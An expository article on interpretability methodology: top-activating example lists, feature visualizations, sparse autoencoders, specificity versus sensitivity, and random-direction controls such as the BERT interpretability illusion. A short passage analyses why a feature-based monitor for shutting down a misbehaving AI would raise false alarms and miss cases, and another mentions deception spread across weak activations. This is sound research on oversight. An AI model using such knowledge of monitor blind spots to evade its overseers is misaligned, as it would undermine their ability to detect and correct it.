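# Top-activating examples and selected visualizations as evidence in neural network interpretability

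## How examples and visualizations come to stand for a neuron or feature

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, and much of its evidence consists of pictures and snippets of text. A researcher takes one small component of a network, finds the inputs that activate it most strongly (or synthesizes an image that does so), and looks for what they have in common. If the nine photographs that most strongly activate some part of an image classifier all show dogs' faces, the caption will probably call that part a dog-face detector. Researchers disagree about how much this evidence proves, partly because the same picture can be used to support quite different claims.

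### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, then applies a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A language model reads its input as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has one activation per token. An image network usually applies the same neuron at every position in the picture, and researchers call the resulting grid of activations a channel.

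A layer with d neurons turns each input into d numbers, or a point in a d-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron. Any other direction v in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and its activation on input x is the dot product φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is the list of neuron activations on x. "Unit" here means whatever someone is trying to interpret, whether a neuron, a channel or a direction.

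Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could apply a random linear transformation to a language model's word embeddings and undo it in the next set of weights. The axes would be completely different, but the model would compute the same thing. This doesn't work where a function like the ReLU acts on each axis separately, and there the architecture makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons.

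Neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

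The leading explanation is superposition. A feature, in this account, is a direction in activation space that, by hypothesis, stands for one concept. (A more precise definition is hard to find. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", and admit that this is slightly circular.) In d dimensions only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, since activity in one feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are seldom active together. *From Approximation to Emergence*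 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in this pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with activation 1 produces a value of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) along each neighbour. It produces negative values along the other two directions, which the ReLU removes. Someone who inspected only the two axes of this network would find mixtures of features.

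Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a model that has one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The researchers stopped trying to build models without polysemantic neurons and worked on decomposing existing models instead.

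### Sparse autoencoders and dead features

Their instrument was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Its decoder adds the features back together to approximate the original activations:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

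Here x is the vector of model activations at one token, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offset that detect feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and c is a constant. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. A common alternative enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the K largest feature activations for each input. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, keeps 64 of 2,048.

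The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features closely. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts and does not refer to meaning. Templeton and colleagues say that this objective is a proxy for the interpretability they are after. Training produces a numbered set of directions, which are named later from displays.

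Some features have no top-activating examples because nothing activates them. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. They found about 2% dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million working features out of 34 million. The cut-off is a choice, and *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) calls a feature dead once it has failed to make the top k over 5 million consecutive embeddings. Bricken and colleagues checked for inactive features during training and reset them to match data the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The share of a dictionary reported as interpretable depends on whether the dead features are included in the denominator.

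### Making a top-activating list

The most common display is a list of top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which a unit's activation is highest. This method has changed little in more than a decade.

1. Pick a corpus and run it through the network with the weights fixed.
2. Record the unit's activation at every token or image patch.
3. Sort the inputs by the highest activation each of them produced.
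4. Keep the top k and discard the rest.
5. Mark the part of each surviving input that set the unit off.
6. Read the survivors and name their common theme.

Steps 1 to 4 are mechanical. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote them as a formula for the image x′ in a held-out set that maximizes φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is the axis of the i-th neuron. Replacing eᵢ with any other direction gives a list for that direction. They tried random directions, and the rows looked about as coherent as those for neurons. Researchers kept discussing this result long afterward. As for k, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, printed the top 9 activations per channel, and Templeton and colleagues printed examples from the top 20.

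Step 5 can change how people interpret the examples. In text, researchers usually highlight tokens. Templeton and colleagues shade each token from white, for no activation, to orange, for the strongest. For images, Zeiler and Fergus used a "deconvnet", which sets every activation in the layer to zero except the one being studied, then runs the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches pixels. The result resembles a fragment of the original photograph with the relevant structure emphasized. The nine image patches for one channel seemed to have little in common, and only these projections showed that the channel responded to grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches would have named the objects in the foreground or found no pattern.

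Step 6 is a judgement by a person or, now often, a language model. A person making it already expects a theme, and a loose enough description will fit most rows. Szegedy and colleagues captioned one row of handwritten digits as showing a unit sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". A reader can't tell from the digits whether that is one concept or two.

### Making a feature visualization

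Instead of searching a dataset one can make the input to order. A feature visualization is a synthetic image whose pixels someone has optimized until a unit's activation is high. Formally, one looks for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The process starts from random noise. The computer works out how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, moves every pixel a little way in the improving direction, and repeats. Ordinary training does the same thing to the weights in order to reduce an error. Here the weights are frozen and the picture changes. Without the penalty, the update is x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, with η the step size, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still states it in that form. The method needs inputs that can change by small amounts. Pixels can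 and words can't, which is why displays for language models consist mostly of dataset examples.

The penalty, or some substitute for it, is indispensable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that plain optimization gives an image "full of noise and nonsensical high-frequency patterns" to which the network nevertheless responds strongly. They sort the remedies into three families:

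- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They suppress the noise, and real edges along with it.
- Transformation robustness means that the image is jittered, rotated or rescaled at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up.
- Learned priors confine the search to images that a second, generative model considers realistic. These give the most photographic results, but a viewer can no longer tell what came from the unit and what from the generative model.

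"Feature Visualization" optimized each image for 2,560 steps. At each step it padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. It represented the image by its spatial frequencies, with the colours decorrelated, instead of by raw pixels. Most of the pictures maximize a whole channel instead of one neuron at one position. A legible visualization therefore depends on both the unit and several decisions about what a legible image should look like.

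Olah and colleagues argue that optimizing an image separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, adds that the most informative images may be missing from the dataset. But a single optimized image shows only one facet of what a unit responds to. One of Olah and colleagues' examples looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they added a term to the objective that rewards a set of images for differing from one another, some of the new images had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be a better description. The dataset examples supported this description, and included a spoon of the right colour and texture. For another unit, the same method produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

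Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Don't trust your eyes* that visualizations usually drive units to much higher activations than any natural image does. A unit may behave differently at those levels than it does on photographs.

### From a few channels to millions of features

Optimized images came first. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) traces gradient ascent on the image to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. Zeiler and Fergus objected that such an image needs careful initialization and gives no information about the variations a unit tolerates, so they showed nine examples per channel. Szegedy and colleagues already treated listing top-activating examples as an established practice, and examined its value. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post announcing the article by Olah and colleagues, made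 the more ambitious claim that feature visualization could show what *every* neuron in a strong vision model detects.

Attention then shifted to language models, where clean neurons turned out to be scarce; Elhage and colleagues thought they were rare in large models. The 2023 and 2024 work on SAEs replaced neurons with learned features but displayed them in the same way. SAE papers from this year, among them *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still do. But there are now far more units to display. An image network has a few thousand channels, and the 2017 article could show every channel of its network in an appendix. Nobody can read the lists of examples for 34 million features, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

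### Three selections

The picking of units is one of three selections behind a printed display, and each can go wrong while the others are in order.

A list of top-activating examples shows only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and inputs that activate it less may look different. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a display tool that lets the reader choose the activation range. For one feature, the strongest examples concern bombs and nuclear weapons, while the highlighted words in a lower range include "troops", "threat" and "states". A short list can also miss a concept. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron in their model for Arabic script and found only one Arabic example. Yet the neuron that best tracked their sparse autoencoder's Arabic feature did fire on Arabic, which was a small part of the mixture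 of non-English languages that activated it.

Papers differ in how they choose which units to show. Zeiler and Fergus showed a random subset of channels, so their figure is a fair sample of channels even though each row contains only the strongest inputs. Bricken and colleagues examine each feature in their detailed case studies over its whole range, but they describe those features as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Units that authors choose because the meaning looks clear or interesting are showcase features. Even a display of random directions can be selected this way. Olah and colleagues note that they picked theirs by hand for interpretability.

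A list of top-activating examples depends on which corpus supplied the inputs, because it can only contain what the corpus contains. In Bricken and colleagues' study, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. If the same feature were run over a corpus with no Arabic, the procedure would still return a top 20, made up of whatever happened to activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries and drew their lists from text alone, without images or chat transcripts. Several of the features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images, which no list from that corpus could have shown. Feature visualization only partly avoids this dependence, since a learned prior depends on the corpus used to train the generative model.

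### Four claims a display may support

How much these selections matter depends on what the display is supposed to show.

The weakest claim is that at least one clean feature exists. Choosing the best case does no harm here, because one good case is enough to support the claim. Bricken and colleagues call their case studies an existence proof, and Templeton and colleagues write of their first four features that the goal is "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist". The claim was worth making in 2023, when it was an open question whether anything clean could be extracted from a polysemantic layer. But a list of top-activating examples isn't enough to show that a feature is clean, because a polysemantic unit's top 20 examples can all fit one pattern.

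A second claim is that this particular feature means X. That requires specificity (X is usually present when the feature is active) and sensitivity (the feature is usually active when X is present). A list of the strongest examples gives evidence of specificity only at the top of the activation range. It gives almost no evidence of sensitivity, because it leaves out cases of X where the feature was inactive. Bricken and colleagues checked both properties against a numerical score for how likely a string was to belong to a category such as Arabic or DNA code. They could do this only for contexts that are easy to define by their characters, and they give text about fantasy games as an example of one that isn't.

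Showing that most features are clean requires a random sample of units, including the failures. No number of showcase features can establish a claim about the whole population. Bricken and colleagues make the argument about most features in a separate section from their existence proof, and Templeton and colleagues likewise warn that their opening examples are not representative. Readers who remember only the pictures tend to merge the claim that clean features exist with the claim that most features are clean.

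The last claim is that the model uses the feature. Activation displays can't show this, however well someone samples them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE, because it learns from activations, could in theory pick up patterns in the data that don't affect what the network does next. Testing the claim requires intervening on the model. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from the activations, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Templeton and colleagues had a feature that fired on bugs in code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, and noted that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs. They then held the feature at three times its maximum while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they held it at minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the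 code would have given without the bug.

The subtraction experiment is better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the feature than the more extreme interventions are. A feature activation that comes out of a ReLU is never negative, and it never reaches three times its observed maximum on the data used to find that maximum. Interventions that set the activation to such values still show that pushing the model along this direction changes its output in a way that fits the label.

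## Why the strongest activations are an unrepresentative sample

Specificity and sensitivity are both conditional probabilities, and they are easy to confuse. Write C for "the concept is present" and a for the unit's activation. Then

specificity = P(C | a > 0) = (active tokens with the concept) / (all active tokens)

sensitivity = P(a > 0 | C) = (active tokens with the concept) / (all tokens with the concept)

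Specificity is the share of a unit's activations that fit the label, and sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. Both have the same numerator, the number of inputs that fit the label and activate the unit, but their denominators can differ a thousandfold. A top-activating list estimates neither quantity. The share of the list that fits the label is P(C | a ≥ tₖ), where C means that the input fits the label, a is the unit's activation, and tₖ is the k-th largest activation in the corpus. This is specificity at a threshold that almost none of the unit's activations reach. The list also can't be used to estimate how many inputs in the corpus fit the label, which is the denominator of sensitivity.

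Papers differ on which of P(C | active) and P(active | C) they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire, so they call P(C | active) recall and P(active | C) precision. Someone who treats the unit as a detector of the concept would swap the two names. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the first convention when they report that one feature's explanation, a set of short word patterns, has precision 0.97 and recall 0.56. The feature fired almost every time a pattern occurred, but the patterns covered only a little over half of the feature's activations.

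### A worked example

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million. On 1,000 of them, the text is about concept A, and the activation averages 8 and always exceeds 2. The other 9,000 come from various unrelated contexts, where the activation averages 1 and never exceeds 2. Concept A occurs on 5,000 tokens in total, so the feature is inactive on 4,000 of them.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
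|---|---|---|
| Does A describe the strongest activations? | A's share of the top 20 | 100% |
| If the feature is active, how likely is A? | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| How much of the feature's total activation falls on A? | 8,000 / 17,000 | 47% |
| If A is present, how likely is the feature to be active? | 1,000 / 5,000 | 20% |

All four figures are correct. The first is the most relevant for predicting what happens when someone forces the feature to a very high value. A reader needs the second to judge whether a transcript mentions A, given that the feature is active somewhere in it. The third measures the share of the feature's contribution to the network that the label accounts for, if contribution is proportional to activation.

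Evaluating a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature fires requires the second and the fourth. The monitor would raise 10,000 alarms, of which 9,000 would be false, and miss 4,000 cases of A. Setting the threshold at 2 would remove every false alarm here but still miss those 4,000 cases. With real features, a threshold seldom separates true cases from false alarms this cleanly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post by a researcher who also trains sparse autoencoders, raises this problem with using the code-error feature to shut down a misbehaving AI. The feature fires on many things that aren't code errors, and a threshold high enough to exclude them would miss some real errors.

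The top 20 would be the same if there were 900,000 mixed contexts instead of 9,000. Specificity would then be about 0.1%, and A's share of the total activation would be under 1%. The top 20 would also be the same if A occurred on only 1,000 tokens, which would make sensitivity 100%.

A specificity of 10% isn't worthless, however. A makes up 0.05% of the corpus, so a token on which the feature fires is 200 times as likely as an average token to be about A. The feature carries real information about A, and "A detector" is still a bad name for it. (Medical researchers use "specificity" for the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent here is the share of tokens without A on which the feature stays inactive, which is 99.9%. Almost any rarely active feature would do as well, which is why that definition is little use for judging labels.)

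Examples drawn evenly from the whole activation range can still be unrepresentative. Suppose the feature's maximum is 16 and a display has one row for each of eight equal intervals between 0 and 16. Seven rows would show only A, and the remaining row would represent 90% of the activations. The post suggests labeling each interval with the fraction of activations it contains. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) plots image-network neurons in eight such intervals and notes that the upper ones contain far fewer inputs. One neuron responds to snow at the top of its range and to dogs lower down, so methods that explain only the top activations miss the dogs.

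### The argument that strong activations matter most

The main defence of top examples concedes that weak activations are less specific and holds that they matter less. Bricken and colleagues write that large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, "so getting their interpretation right matters most". In the model they studied this is close to a mathematical fact. It has one layer, and the outputs of that layer feed almost directly into the logits, the scores for each possible next token. A feature with activation f and direction d changes the logits by roughly

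Δlogits ≈ f · (dW)

where W combines the fixed weights between the layer and the logits. An activation of 8 therefore moves every logit eight times as far as an activation of 1. The relation is approximate because a normalization step rescales the result by a factor that depends on everything else in the layer. When Bricken and colleagues deleted their Arabic feature, the predictions changed more in the places where it had been more active, as the formula implies.

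The formula ranks individual activations by size of effect, but strong activations don't necessarily account for most of what a feature does, because weak ones are usually much more common. To check this, Bricken and colleagues borrowed the "expected value plot" from *curve detectors*, a study of image-network neurons that respond to curved lines. The plot weights each activation by its size, the same method that gave the 47% for A above. For the Arabic feature, most of the total came from Arabic text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) repeats the defence and the plot for a feature that predicts the word "board" when an earlier sequence is repeating, and again most of the total came from examples that fit the label. The defence works for those two features but fails for the invented one, where more than half of the activation falls outside the label. Researchers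 can't tell from the top 20 examples whether the defence works for a given feature.

Weak activations can also add up on a single token. Suppose one feature with activation 8 pushes a logit up by 8, while 100 others with activation 1 each push it up or down by 1 at random. The random pushes typically sum to about 10 (the square root of 100) up or down, and a downward sum of that size is enough to cancel the strong feature. If all 100 push the same way, they sum to 100. This can happen even in a one-layer model where the formula holds exactly.

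In a deep model, the formula is in doubt. Bricken and colleagues say in a note that for larger models the claim rests on "a lot of conjectures and heuristic arguments", such as the abundance of linear pathways through the network. They add that it must hold for sufficiently small activations by continuity. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so doubling a tiny activation roughly doubles its effect. But this doesn't help to compare an activation of 1 with one of 8, and it helps even less with activations on different inputs, where the slope may differ. Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires only when its input passes 5. A small activation that raises this input from 4.9 to 5.1 has more effect than a large one that raises another neuron's input from 8 to 16, if that other neuron's output doesn't affect the rest of the network.

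Templeton and colleagues nevertheless state the claim without this qualification for Claude 3 Sonnet, a much deeper model. They have some evidence that weak activations are dispensable, since rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity at the low end without increasing reconstruction error much. This is expected if the error from dropping an activation grows with the square of that activation. If we weight activations by their squares and give every token its group's average, A's share in the worked example is 64,000 out of 73,000, or 88%. That figure is the relevant one for the accuracy of the reconstruction, while the earlier 47% measures A's share of the push on the output.

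Reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to behaviour, though. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-4 with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 98.2% of the predictive performance it would have lost if those activations had been set to zero. But it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

One commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that activation size "really does matter", because removing small activations hurts the model's predictions less than removing large ones does. But the commenter also worries about circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes something. If a later feature adds up the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment, someone who understands the bridge feature only when it is strong doesn't understand the later feature when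 both inputs are weak. Weak activations of several features might also jointly represent something like deception that none of them represents strongly alone. The commenter counts the code-error experiment as evidence against that possibility, but setting one feature to minus five times its maximum doesn't show that the others were unimportant.

Another question in the post is how many tokens have at least one strongly active feature, for example one above half its maximum. If most tokens have none, labels that hold only for strong activations leave most of the text unexplained, however accurate they are. This seems to be the right question to put to the defence, and answering it only requires counting those tokens.

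### When the concept is present and the unit is inactive

A top-activating list contains only inputs that activated the unit strongly. A label that is too broad fits all of them, and the list leaves out the inputs that would refute it, where the concept is present but the unit doesn't activate.

In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on only the first three. The correct label is "pet", but "animal" also fits every image that activated the unit, so P(C | active) is 1 for both, where C is the concept the label names. Only the images that didn't activate the unit show that "animal" is too broad. When they are included, P(active | C) is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". The label "dog" is too narrow, because the unit fires on every dog but one of its three activations is on the cat.

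Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scoring methods can detect a label that covers too many inputs. Starting from a correct label, they marked extra inputs at random as containing the concept until the number of marked inputs had doubled, then checked whether the score fell. A score based only on strongly activating inputs fell for none of the units they tried, in image or language models. Adding a few random inputs to the strong ones does not reliably fix this. A correlation between label and activation detected the extra marks over 99% of the time with uniformly sampled inputs, but only about 60% of the time with 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. A small random sample is likely to miss the extra marks when they are rare. If they cover 0.1% of the corpus, 25 random inputs have only a 2.5% chance of including one.

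Gao and colleagues describe the same failure in text. A feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" received a high score. They expect such errors to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific, because a narrower feature fits under more labels that are too broad.

A feature can fail to fire on text that fits its label even when the label is accurate. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, the Arabic feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature fired on those same examples. Researchers call a systematic version of this "feature absorption". For example, a general mathematics feature stops firing on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. The general feature's top-activating examples would not reveal this gap.

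Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who didn't know which texts were which judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% of those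 that did activate it. So about 6% of the features that scored well on interpretability missed at least half of the inputs that resembled their own examples, and no list of top-activating examples would identify those features.

Strong activations also tend to survive paraphrasing better than weak ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that keep only the K largest feature activations on each token. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active. Features just above the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A feature's top-activating inputs usually put it far above the cutoff, so anyone who tests a label by rewording those inputs will tend to overestimate how reliably the feature responds.

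K mattered more than the size of the dictionary. For features active on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at K = 32 to 0.497 at K = 128, while reconstruction improved. Huang and colleagues caution that some rare features may respond to particular words, so a paraphrase should not activate them.

### Choosing among thousands of features

Choosing which features to print adds a second bias to the one from choosing which inputs to show. If 1% of a 4,000-feature dictionary looks clean, a paper has 40 clean features to choose from, which is more than most papers print. At the same rate, the 12 million working features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would contain 120,000 clean ones. A paper can therefore show ten clean features whether 1% or 90% of its dictionary looks clean.

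Authors often have good reasons for the features they choose. Templeton and colleagues chose four opening features with straightforward interpretations because automated ratings would be more reliable on them. Even studies that sample at random have to filter. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, then dropped any that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or that stopped firing when the text was shortened. That left 2,061 features, and they note that the filter may favour simpler ones.

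Selection can also make features look clean when none are. Suppose a dictionary has 4,000 equally messy features, and each of a feature's top 20 examples has an 80% chance of fitting the best available label. If the examples were independent, a feature would have a 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, chance of a perfect list, and around 46 features would have one. Someone searching for the best lists would find about as many perfect ones as in a dictionary of the same size where 1% of features really were clean. With 12 million features, about 11 would have perfect lists even if each example had only a 50% chance of fitting. Perfect lists are more common in practice than this calculation suggests, because near-duplicate texts can fill a list with one theme, which makes the examples dependent, and because the reader chooses the label after seeing the examples.

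## Controls with random directions and untrained networks

A random control estimates how often a procedure would produce a clean-looking list of examples if there were nothing to find. It repeats the procedure with some part randomized. That part can be the unit (a random direction instead of a neuron), the examples (random sentences instead of the top ones), the network's weights, or part of the sparse autoencoder. These controls test different claims, so a list or visualization can pass one and fail another.

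### Random directions in trained image networks

Szegedy and colleagues ran the first kind of control, testing random directions with handwritten digits and with photographs in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Their captions for random directions are as definite as those for neurons. For example, they describe one direction as "sensitive to lower left loop". They concluded that the semantic information in these layers belongs to the whole space of activations, and that individual neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

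The evidence is a few printed rows. The paper gives no count of how many directions produced a coherent row, and no ratings from people who didn't know which rows were which. The networks were also trained ones, so the control tests whether neurons are special, and can't test whether the network learned anything. A trained network tends to place similar images close together, which may be enough to make the lists coherent. For any direction v of length 1,

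|φ(x) · v − φ(x′) · v| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

so two inputs that lie close together have similar activations along every direction. If one looped 2 reaches the top of a list, its near neighbours can't be far behind, and the row has a theme whatever v is.

### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the same control on text, with counts and partly blinded raters. They ran BERT, a language model from 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes at a special token representing the whole sentence.

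The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a consistent pattern within each corpus, but the pattern differed between corpora. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's stadium talks or a Battle of Britain dogfight. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Any one of these lists would have made a convincing figure. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion.

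To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set.

| Set of ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
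|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The gap between top-activating lists and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison of neurons with random directions is much less precise because it uses only 25 and 33 lists. The true difference could be about 20 percentage points in favor of either, so neurons could be noticeably better than random directions without this experiment detecting it.

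People also readily find themes in random sentences. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. When both saw one, it covered about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with nearly seven in the top-activating lists. Someone who accepts any theme that fits half the sentences will therefore accept many patterns that arise by chance.

Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. It's unclear how many neurons this average covers. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, which suggests the annotators judged 25 lists in total, rather than 25 neurons in each corpus.

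### Why the lists were coherent and inconsistent

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame three things. The corpora are idiosyncratic, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

The first explains why a direction's apparent meaning changes between corpora. A linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using its 768 activation values. Each corpus therefore occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between corpora.

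Closeness would explain why there are patterns at all, by the inequality above. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a list's ten sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. If the theme comes from one neighbourhood, the two distributions should overlap. On a measure from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). This difference is decent evidence that closeness contributes to the patterns, but because both overlaps are small, it is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that closeness is their main source.

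A few unusual sentences also recur across the neurons' top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others fill 48% of the places in these lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric fills 56 places. The lists therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the outlying questions.

As for annotator error, the six annotators differed greatly in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

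Directions in BERT can still have meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction everywhere in the space; dataset-level concepts, which do so only within one corpus's region; and local concepts, which form clusters with no direction of their own. To look for the first two, they sorted each corpus's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs, but between 23% and 30% had one in single corpora. About 2% had one in all four corpora, which chance would almost never produce. So there are real global directions, but these trends run through the whole range of activations, and the top ten sentences may have something else in common or may mix several concepts that the direction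 encodes.

### Two objections to the BERT experiment

One objection is that the experiment used the wrong kind of neuron. BERT's final layer adds its result to a running sum and normalizes the total, without applying a function like the ReLU to each axis separately. By the argument that Elhage and colleagues made about word embeddings, nothing then favours the axes over other directions, so neurons should do about as well as random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believe the illusion occurs there too, but the same objection applies to those layers. Someone who studies neurons directly after a ReLU, or the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, can fairly reply that this experiment did not test their units.

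This objection limits what the experiment shows about neurons, but it gives more reason to doubt the lists as evidence. If a single neuron in this layer is not especially likely to have a meaning, then annotators saw a pattern in 80% of lists where there was no particular reason to expect one.

The label could still be wrong for most of what activates the unit if one large, diverse corpus replaced the four narrow ones. There would be only one list, so there would be no contradiction to notice. For each neuron and each pair of corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the activations in the two top-ten lists covered overlapping ranges. Only 38% did. In the other 62%, every sentence in one list had a higher activation than every sentence in the other, so merging the two corpora would reproduce only the stronger list. If neuron 221 is such a case, its merged list might contain only songs.

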